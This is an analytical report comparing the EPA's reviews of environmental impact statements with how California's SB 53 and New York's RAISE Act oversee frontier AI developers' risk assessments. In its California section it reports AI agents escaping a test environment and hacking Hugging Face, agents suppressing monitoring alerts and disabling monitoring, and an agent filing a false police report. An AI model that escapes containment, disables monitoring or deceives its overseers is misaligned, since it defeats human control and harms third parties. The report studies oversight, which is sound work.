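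- Concerns: the final statement should address harms to health or the environment, gaps in the analysis, or both.
- Inadequate: the analysis was so deficient that nobody could meaningfully assess the impacts.
- Unsatisfactory: the impacts were bad enough that the project should not proceed as proposed, and the EPA might refer it to the CEQ.

The categories could overlap, so a letter could call a draft both inadequate and unsatisfactory, much like the old EU-3. But the new list had no equivalent of the old 2, which marked real but repairable gaps in a draft's evidence. A draft with such gaps now fell under "concerns", as did a draft with complete evidence about a moderately harmful project, and readers had to work out from the letter which problem the EPA meant.

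The "inadequate" finding kept most of the consequences of a rating of 3. EPA headquarters had to agree to the finding, and staff had to raise the problem with the lead agency before sending the letter. The EPA would then ask for a supplemental draft and begin talks with the agency.

### The instructions of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the EPA narrowed its reviews. In the memo *Clean Air Act Section 309 and National Environmental Policy Act Section 102(2)(C)*, deputy administrator Fotouhi (2026) told staff to comment only on matters that the EPA's own statutes cover, such as air and water quality, and to cite the statute each time. Staff should not express broad policy preferences, ask for analysis unrelated to an environmental statute, or raise hypothetical impacts that would not break any law. Fotouhi added that the EPA may choose not to comment on an action, whereas the 2023 policy had been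 to comment on every draft.

The EPA (2026) said in a press release that earlier administrations had "sometimes misused" the process to obstruct projects they disliked. It cited a sixteen-page letter on a coal mine that covered climate change, noise and the social cost of greenhouse gases. The law firm Bracewell (2026) described the memo as an attempt to stop the EPA from acting as a broad arbiter of environmental policy.

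The EPA seems to have dropped the "inadequate" finding. Fotouhi still wants reviewers' letters to identify missing analysis and unsupported assumptions, and to make clear when a comment concerns the adequacy of the analysis rather than the project's compliance with the law. But he does not offer "inadequate" as a category or attach any consequence to it. In a guide for reviewers issued the same day, the EPA (2026) mentions comments on "EIS adequacy" as part of the job, but the only finding it names is "unsatisfactory", which still needs headquarters' approval. Neither document expressly repeals the 2023 manual, so a reviewer could perhaps still argue for using the old category, though nothing in the new instructions suggests this will happen.

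| | 1984 manual (grades until October 2018) | 2023 manual | June 2026 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding on the project | LO, EC, EO or EU | No concerns, concerns or unsatisfactory | Only "unsatisfactory" has a name |
| Finding on the document | 1, 2 or 3 | "Inadequate", or gaps listed under "concerns" | Comments on adequacy, with no named finding |
| Headquarters must approve | EU and 3 | Unsatisfactory and inadequate | Unsatisfactory |

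Fotouhi also changed how the EPA reviews final statements. Reviewers should now focus on potentially significant impacts that came to light after the draft, whereas the 2023 manual told them to return to the major issues that the EPA had raised and the lead agency had not resolved. If a lead agency ignores criticism of its evidence, the EPA may therefore repeat less of that criticism when it reviews the final statement.

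The EPA complained that review letters had strayed into climate policy and "environmental justice." That complaint is about which subjects reviewers may raise, and it doesn't justify barring them from rating the evidence on a permitted subject as inadequate. Most of the EPA's 2010 criticism of NorthMet was about water and wetlands, so a reviewer could probably still make it under the new rules, but couldn't summarize it with a rating of 3 or "inadequate."

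### Referral rules and the permitting laws

Most of the rules on referrals are gone. After an executive order by President Trump, the CEQ rescinded its NEPA regulations, effective April 2025, according to Bracewell. The regulations included the procedure for referrals, which an undated page on the CEQ's website still describes. Other departments had relied on that procedure to make 11 of the 27 referrals on the CEQ's list.

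The EPA can still refer projects to the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) because that power comes from Section 309 of the Clean Air Act. EPA's *Referrals to the Council on Environmental Quality* (2026) describes the power as "independent from any referral under NEPA". It keeps the three criteria from the 2023 manual but omits the examples given for one of them, environmental justice and greenhouse gas emissions. The EPA still aims to refer a project within 25 days of the notice of the final statement, but one of its senior officials can now extend the deadline. It is less clear how the CEQ would handle a referral, since the rescinded regulations also set its deadlines and its options for responding.

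The 2018 proposal to abolish the review power did not become law, and Section 309 was still the legal basis for the EPA's 2026 instructions. Congress amended NEPA in 2023. Bracewell reports that an impact statement can now have at most 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and that agencies have two years to write one. Agencies may therefore move more of the evidence into supporting reports, which would make a reviewer's access to those reports more important. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges should defer substantially to agencies on the scope of their environmental reviews, so lead agencies have less reason to fear that a critical EPA letter will help opponents win in court.

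### Limits of the EPA as a benchmark

The EPA's reviews were only advisory. Fotouhi quotes a 1991 federal appeals court decision holding that a lead agency "does not have to follow EPA's comments slavishly" but has to take them seriously. In the NorthMet case, the EPA also had leverage over the wetlands permit, so a reviewer of AI risk assessments that could only publish a grade would probably achieve less than the EPA did with PolyMet and the lead agencies.

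The EPA also answered to the same president as the agencies it rated, and so did the CEQ, which received its referrals. An administrator who called another department's project unsatisfactory was asking the White House to overrule a colleague. The grades existed only in a manual, so Bolen could end them with a memo, without a vote in Congress or a public consultation. Under the 2023 manual, Section 309 reviews also did not cover statements that the EPA wrote itself.

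Finally, the EPA judged federal agencies, which have to publish their drafts for public comment and do not lose customers over a bad grade. A company might lose sales or see its share price fall, which would give it a stronger reason to improve its assessment, but also to lobby against the grader or sue it. The EPA's reviewers could also read the technical reports behind the NorthMet draft, whereas an AI developer can withhold such material unless the law or a contract gives the reviewer access.

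## California: developers assess themselves and the state enforces what they publish

Under SB 53, each large frontier AI developer must write, publish and follow its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can sue if it fails to. Developers also send the state some documents in confidence, but no state office approves or grades them. No California official has the job of reviewing a developer's evidence and publicly calling it inadequate, as the EPA could do with draft environmental impact statements under its 1984 manual.

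### What a developer publishes and files

The first document is the safety framework, which the developer posts on its own website and does not have to send to anyone. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. Some concern the models, such as the capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, and the review of those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use. Others concern the company, such as how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The last topic is the risk from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

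The word "approaches" leaves nearly everything to the developer, because SB 53 sets no minimum threshold and requires no particular test or safeguard. For example, a developer could probably comply on outside evaluators by writing that it hires them when its own staff see a need. (California also passed two audit laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405.) Under SB 53, a developer must review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, so a developer can loosen a threshold before explaining why.

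The model report is due by the day the developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer also has some say over when a report is required, since its framework describes how it decides whether a modification is big enough to need one. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as a release. A model used only by the company's own staff and systems never needs a public report, however capable it is.

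A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. That text is useful to an investigator, but the act sets no such rule for test results that the developer left out of the document and only summarized.

The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency. It does this every three months unless it notifies Cal OES in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The act requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but not these summaries.

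Finally, a developer must tell Cal OES about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act counts four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
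- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or gets hurt.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke that behavior don't count.

This list is narrow enough that it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the first three kinds don't seem to fit. The fourth might, but a company could dispute whether its agents had deceived it and whether the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

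| Document | Who receives it | Who has to read it | What the public cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, on the developer's website | Nobody | Redacted passages |
| Model report | The public, on the developer's website | Nobody | Redacted passages and the full assessment behind the summaries |
| Summary of internal-use assessments | Cal OES | Nobody | All of it |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Cal OES | Cal OES | The report itself, which is exempt from public-records requests |

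### What Cal OES and the Attorney General can do

Cal OES mostly receives and passes on information. It runs the reporting channels, including one for the public to report incidents. It can forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES may let developers follow a federal reporting regime instead of California's if the federal one is at least as strict, even if California receives nothing under it.

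SB 53 does not let Cal OES reject a document, ask for the assessment behind a summary, question a developer's staff, test a model, delay a release or impose a fine. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the clause on forwarding reports does not mention the internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether a Cal OES official who found a summary alarming could pass it to the Attorney General.

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can't reject a document in advance either, but he can take a developer to court afterwards. SB 53 gives him no new investigative powers. Under his existing general powers, he can subpoena documents and answers from a company he is investigating before he files a lawsuit. He could use a subpoena to get the full assessment behind a model report. He first needs some reason to investigate, though, because the act doesn't provide for routine checks.

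A developer's own staff can alert the state to problems. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from preventing employees who handle the risk of critical incidents from telling the Attorney General that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also forbids punishing them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that speaking up probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

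These protections are probably the act's strongest safeguard for sound assessments, since the people who ran the tests know best whether they were any good. But an employee who thinks an assessment is scientifically weak is protected only if they can connect that weakness to a breach of the act or to a specific danger.

The Attorney General's office also needs people who understand the answers it gets. Bonta told Reuters he was building in-house expertise through an AI oversight and accountability program, as Mediafax reported in *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. The office's other AI cases include an investigation of sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot Grok.

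### The grounds for a penalty

A large frontier developer can face a penalty for failing to publish or file a compliant document, failing to report an incident, making a forbidden statement, or failing to comply with its own framework. The court sets the penalty according to severity, up to $1 million per violation. The act doesn't define a single violation, so it is unclear whether keeping a model on the market for three months without a promised safeguard counts as one violation or one for each day. If it counts as one, the maximum penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, and a far smaller share for the leading ones. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have some of the same duties, but the act sets no penalty for them.

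A completeness check would easily catch a failure to publish. Two other grounds for enforcement, false statements and broken promises, involve the content of the documents and mostly lead to a consistency check.

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their framework. Neither ban covers a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a materially false or misleading claim that was honest but unreasonable is still a violation.

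The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A developer that sincerely misreads its own framework and breaks it has still committed a violation, although a court could treat it as less severe. The duty to follow the framework is therefore stronger than the duty not to make false statements, and violations of it are easier to prove if the framework is precise. For example, if a framework promises that an outside team will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and the developer skips the test for one release, the Attorney General would need only the framework and the developer's records to prove the violation.

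If the developer runs the test with two testers who have only an afternoon and no relevant expertise, it has still kept its promise. The EPA could object to NorthMet's three groundwater wells because EPA reviewers were judging the evidence. Under rules like California's, three wells would be a violation only if a published plan had called for four.

The exception's requirement that a statement be reasonable gives the state a small opening to check whether an assessment is sound. If a developer announced that a model posed no catastrophic risk based on a single afternoon's test, the Attorney General could argue that no reasonable company would have made that claim. But he would first have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading, which is hard without better tests than the developer's. A developer can also protect itself by publishing the weaknesses along with the conclusion.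 Anthropic's biology assessment of Mythos 5.2 includes numbers that count against its conclusion, so a reader may find the conclusion weak but would struggle to call it misleading.

The act therefore gives developers a reason to be candid in their model reports but vague in their frameworks. Public pressure discourages vague frameworks, because a developer that weakens its framework has to publish the change and justify it.

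### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came in February 2026, about five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. This meant OpenAI thought the model might be good enough at coding to help cause significant cyber harm. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

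OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at the high level in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 and that the group had misread the framework. In its view, the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it said the model had not shown it, based on proxy tests (tests of something related that is easier to measure) and the judgment of internal experts, including its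 Safety Advisory Group.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

SB 53 is much better suited to the first of the two separate disputes here, which is about what the framework means. A judge can decide that by reading the framework, much as judges read contracts. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI broke its framework, even if it believed in good faith that it had complied. That belief would help OpenAI only against the separate charge that its claim to have complied was false.

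If anything, the clarification in the safety report weakens OpenAI's position. The law binds a developer to its framework, and OpenAI explained what its framework meant in the report on the disputed release itself. If the new reading was a material change, OpenAI also had to publish an amended framework with a justification within 30 days. A later amendment would not obviously excuse a breach at the time of the release.

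The second dispute matters only if OpenAI's reading is right. Whether the safeguards were required would then depend on whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy, which is a question about the soundness of OpenAI's assessment. To win, the Attorney General would have to show that the proxy tests missed something, without an agreed measure of long-range autonomy. If a court instead took the framework to require only that OpenAI's experts make a judgment, the fact that they made one might settle the dispute in OpenAI's favor. The benchmark results are decent evidence for the Midas Project's side, but they are also proxies for long-range autonomy.

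Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By December 2026, ten months later, it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have investigated and dropped the matter, may still be working on it, or may never have started, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that OpenAI complied. SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to answer a complaint or publish a finding, whereas the EPA had to make its comments public.

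Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Companies adopt a safety plan of their choice, change it when they need to, and must not violate it or lie about it. He is right that the law requires little, but the case also shows that even minimal requirements are hard to enforce when a company wrote the standard, admits that it is ambiguous and runs the only tests.

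### The lawsuits of November 2026

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known so far. The state has acted against OpenAI, but under older and more general laws.

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. His office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta said at the time that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

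On 16 November the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI, alleging in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company misled the public about how safely it tests its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised strict controls and constant monitoring, but deliberately left out safeguards during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Much of the case compares OpenAI's conduct with its own statements and policies, which is the kind of case SB 53 was meant to make easier.

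The suit's two claims, however, are public nuisance and violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). SB 53 could still matter, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice and the act preserves remedies under existing law.

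There are good reasons to prefer the older laws here. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that breaking into one platform falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The attack also happened during testing, when no model report was due. And SB 53 offers only a civil penalty, whereas under the older laws Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But the fines he seeks are much smaller, at $2,500 per defendant for each violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million, so their total would depend on how many violations the court counts.

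The nuisance claim comes closer to a soundness check than anything in SB 53. California argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value, so the court may have to consider whether the safeguards were good enough, not just whether they matched what OpenAI had promised. Bonta compared this to the rule that people shouldn't build or test a car or a toy that can hurt people "without proper safeguards", according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But this kind of review happens only after something has gone wrong, and it judges the company's conduct. A written risk assessment would be at most one piece of evidence.

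The case also shows how much the state can learn by subpoena. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The state says it otherwise received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, a developer under formal investigation withheld the kind of detail a reviewer would need to judge an assessment. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out over a problem at every major AI lab, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet.

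The state alleges that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This allegation may matter for SB 53 later. The behavior resembles the last topic on the framework list and the fourth kind of critical incident, provided that the agents used deception and that this raised the risk of catastrophe. The public would not be able to see any report OpenAI filed with Cal OES about it.

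Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, again under the Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin LLP, 2026) lists incidents such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police, and seeks a court order rather than money. If a judge lets the case proceed, the groups may be able to demand internal documents from all five developers, which no one can do under SB 53 without the Attorney General.

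## New York: a registration office that receives assessments and may start reviewing them

New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53, including its definitions and the documents it requires. The main difference is that New York has set up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to administer its law. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

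From 1 January 2027, DIGIT will receive developers' filings, forward some of them to other agencies and write an annual report. The law does not expressly let DIGIT demand the full assessment behind a summary, and it sets out no procedure for declaring an assessment inadequate. But DIGIT can write regulations that require developers to send it more information, and officials say that a new research center will help it review safety frameworks. DIGIT could therefore start reviewing assessments, although the law doesn't require it to.

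### Registration, deadlines and penalties

A large frontier developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement lists the company's names and offices, its main owners and three people the state can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. DIGIT opened an online registration portal on 10 November 2026.

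If a company fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) after a hearing. The Paypers reported that when the portal opened, a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

The law doesn't require the registration statement to cover safety. Unlike a typical licensing body, DIGIT has no express power to reject the statement on the grounds that the developer's risk assessment is weak. Registration does make completeness easier to check, because DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Anyone can use it to see which companies must post a safety framework and check whether they have. SB 53 doesn't require such a list.

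New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it knows enough to reasonably believe one has. A developer that monitors its models badly may therefore get a later deadline. If OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only from Hugging Face, as California alleges, the 72 hours would not have started until Hugging Face told it. It is also doubtful that the attack would have counted as an incident in New York, since the definition is the same as California's.

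Like California, New York requires developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. A developer that wants a different schedule needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give written notice. The department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. The summary for the first full quarter under the law would be due on 30 April 2027.

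The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, on the same four grounds as in California. If a developer released three models without a safeguard promised in its framework, and a court counted each release as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $7 million.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' rules on frameworks and model reports identical, but their wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording gives its Attorney General a stronger argument that a one-sentence entry on outside evaluators, for example, breaks the law, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for the evaluators.

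New York's act is weaker than SB 53 in one respect, because it has no protections of its own for employees who report a danger or a violation. They would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### What DIGIT can do with a weak assessment

Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, DIGIT must review the incident reports that developers file, but no other document. It may read a developer's summary of its risk assessment, but it doesn't have to. That summary could say that a model the developer uses internally is below a dangerous threshold, and leave out that about a third of the developer's own re-runs put the model above it. Anthropic's re-runs for Mythos 5.2 had that result, which Anthropic did publish.

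A DIGIT official who reads the summary and wants the underlying data can ask for it, but the law doesn't require the company to answer. The disclosure statement only has to name people responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office. The Department of Financial Services can send examiners into a bank, but the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no comparable right to inspect an AI developer.

DIGIT could instead pass the summary to the Attorney General. It is unclear whether Cal OES may do that in California, but New York's law allows DIGIT to forward summaries and incident reports to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public documents, so it probably covers the summaries too. The omission in this example could therefore lead to a lawsuit, and the Attorney General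 could subpoena the missing data. But the case would be about whether the summary misled DIGIT. If the developer had included the awkward re-runs and still drawn an unconvincing conclusion, DIGIT would have little to refer.

Other states might eventually see these filings too. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That could help a state such as California, whose own office has a much longer reporting deadline.

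DIGIT's strongest tool is probably its power to write regulations. The law lets it "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides these would help safety and transparency. Its examples include having developers send the office their frameworks, which they otherwise only have to post online. Since the list is open-ended, DIGIT could perhaps also ask for the full internal-use assessments, or for the test results behind a model report. A developer could object that the legislature chose summaries and that the office can't replace them with something more demanding. If the rule survived that objection, a developer that ignored it would probably face the same penalties as one that failed to file a document named in the act.

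Creating a grade by regulation would be harder. The clause covers information that developers must report or publish, and doesn't mention DIGIT's opinion of it. The EPA's grades weren't in a statute either, but they only added a scale to the public reviews that Section 309 already required, and DIGIT has no similar duty to publish reviews.

DIGIT also has a political reason to be careful. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that an executive order President Trump issued in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states shouldn't dictate national policy. A rule that went well beyond California's requirements would make New York a more obvious target.

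### The annual report and the secrecy rules

DIGIT's best opportunity to comment publicly is the annual report it must produce from 2028. The report will contain anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, recommended changes to the law, and "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". Only the incident information has to be anonymous, so DIGIT could probably write that a named company's published framework has no usable threshold for cyberattacks, as long as it didn't reveal trade secrets or anything that would endanger security.

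This would be New York's nearest equivalent to an EPA comment letter, but much slower. The EPA commented while the lead agency could still change its statement, whereas DIGIT's first report will come a year after the law takes effect. By then, developers will probably have replaced most of the models they released in early 2027. The law requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor and legislative leaders but doesn't expressly require publication. The governor's office has promised a public report, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

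The public can't use New York's Freedom of Information Law to get the incident reports or anything that DIGIT forwards to another agency. The act also exempts reports of internal-use assessments, but it mistakenly cites section 1421, which covers published documents, instead of section 1422, which contains the duty to send summaries. A court would probably overlook the mistake, since the act elsewhere requires DIGIT to set up a confidential channel for the summaries. The exemption doesn't mention unredacted frameworks, so if DIGIT asked for those, it would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets or write new confidentiality rules.

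As a result, outsiders may never know whether DIGIT had doubts about an assessment. The EPA could be wrong or timid, but people could read its letters and argue about them.

### What the legislature took out

S6953-B, the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, would have given outside reviewers more material to review. It would have required a large developer to have a "safety and security protocol" before releasing a model, according to Touma's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and could not have released a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

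That last rule mattered most for judging assessments because it would have let the Attorney General argue in court that a developer's conclusion was wrong, even if the developer had followed its own protocol exactly and described it honestly. She would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, which is difficult when the developer has the best evidence, but the rule about test records would have helped. The penalties were also ten times higher, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Mondaq reported.

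Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one based on California's law. A framework and a model report replaced the protocol. Borgia, interviewed for Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, saw many similarities between the protocol and the framework, and thought the framework put more emphasis on risk assessment and mitigation. But the amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the rule on repeatable tests.

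Hochul argued that the change gave the two states a "unified benchmark", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. This has some merit, since a company can write one framework for both. The amendment also created DIGIT, along with the registration fees, the summaries of internal-use assessments and the power to make regulations. New York may now collect better evidence through this office, but it no longer has a legal standard for judging whether a release is safe.

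### Promises that go further than the law

Officials have described DIGIT in broader terms than the act supports. In its statement on the December signing, the governor's office said that DIGIT "will assess large frontier developers", which sounds like a review, but under the final act the department assesses only the fee each developer owes. Similarly, WRFA's account of the governor's September 2026 announcement mentions "quarterly assessments" of catastrophic risk. The law requires summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that did no new assessment in a quarter may have nothing new to send.

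| | What the law provides | What officials have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on risk | Summaries of internal-use assessments | Quarterly assessments |
| Safety frameworks | Developers post them online, and DIGIT may consider a rule requiring them to send copies | DIGIT and a research center will review the frameworks that companies submit |
| Judging a developer | DIGIT must review incident reports only | DIGIT will "assess" large developers |
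| Testing models | Nothing | The center will test advanced AI systems |
| Annual report | Goes to the governor and legislative leaders | Will be public |

The state can keep some of these promises without new legal powers. Anyone can review a published framework, and the state can pay researchers to test commercially available models. It is harder to tell whether DIGIT and the center will have enough staff and access to do this well.

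### DIGIT's staff and money

Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, is DIGIT's deputy director for the RAISE Act and was its first full-time hire. The governor announced his appointment on 21 September 2026. Department of Financial Services staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the governor's office promised more full-time staff over the following weeks and months, according to WRFA.

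The state budget includes $10.4 million to carry out the act, which will pay for a team and computer systems. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reported that by late September the state had not said how large DIGIT would become.

A compliance lawyer is a sensible choice for an office that has to register companies, track deadlines and notice when a developer breaks its own rules. Judging whether an assessment is sound requires scientists who know, for example, whether a biology test with 16 participants can show that a model is below a threshold. They are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than a state agency can.

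The fees could help, because the law makes large developers pay DIGIT's operating costs in proportionate shares. A developer can't switch to a more lenient office, as it could switch auditors. The department decides what each company owes, so a larger DIGIT need not cost taxpayers much. But only a few companies pay, and they may lobby to keep the office small.

### The center at Binghamton

On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

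The center will have more than 80 researchers from around the state. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reported that its interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's head of research. The researchers will use the computers of Empire AI, a consortium of universities with about $340 million of public money and $160 million of private investment. The Paypers reports that the center itself has $55 million in donations and capital. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) mentions $30 million from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others, which is presumably part of that $55 million.

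With that money and staff, the center is better equipped than DIGIT to judge whether an assessment is sound. Its researchers plan to study whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). They could, for instance, repeat a developer's published test on the released model and compare the scores. They could also explain why a framework's threshold for biological weapons is too vague to be useful.

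But the RAISE Act doesn't mention the center. Engadget points out that the center can only study what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. It also leaves out released models with their safeguards removed, which testers need to measure what a model could do if someone got past the filters. A developer might voluntarily give the center access to these models, but the developer could then set conditions, as Anthropic did when it kept the right to redact METR's review.

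DIGIT might be able to share some of its confidential filings with the center, but the law is unclear. DIGIT may forward internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and a state university arguably qualifies. But DIGIT also has to restrict access to authorized personnel, and many of the center's researchers may work for private universities, as both interim directors do. Even with the summaries, the researchers would not have the tests behind them unless DIGIT wrote a rule requiring those too.

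The center is also supposed to help DIGIT review frameworks, but it's unclear whether those reviews will be public. A developer that gets a bad review has no legal duty to respond, though a published one could still embarrass the company into fixing its framework or give the Attorney General a reason to look more closely. If the reviews stay inside DIGIT, they would mainly help it decide which cases to refer and which regulations to write.

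### The Attorney General's AI unit

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will be part of her office's Economic Justice Division and will also provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Its work will include chatbot safety, digital scams and data privacy, so it will have to divide its attention between these and catastrophic risk.

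Ten days after the announcement, the office was still looking for attorneys to staff the unit, as Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) noted. In September, James had also urged AI industry workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. Such tips may be more useful than the quarterly summaries, because an employee can reveal what a summary left out.

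James can act without a referral from DIGIT. New York's general law against repeated fraud or illegality in business lets her subpoena a company and ask a court to order it to change its practices. The RAISE Act provides only civil penalties, but it preserves existing remedies. She can therefore get evidence that DIGIT can't, though only when investigating a possible violation. The RAISE Act also gives her no standard for deciding that an honest assessment was too weak to justify releasing a model.

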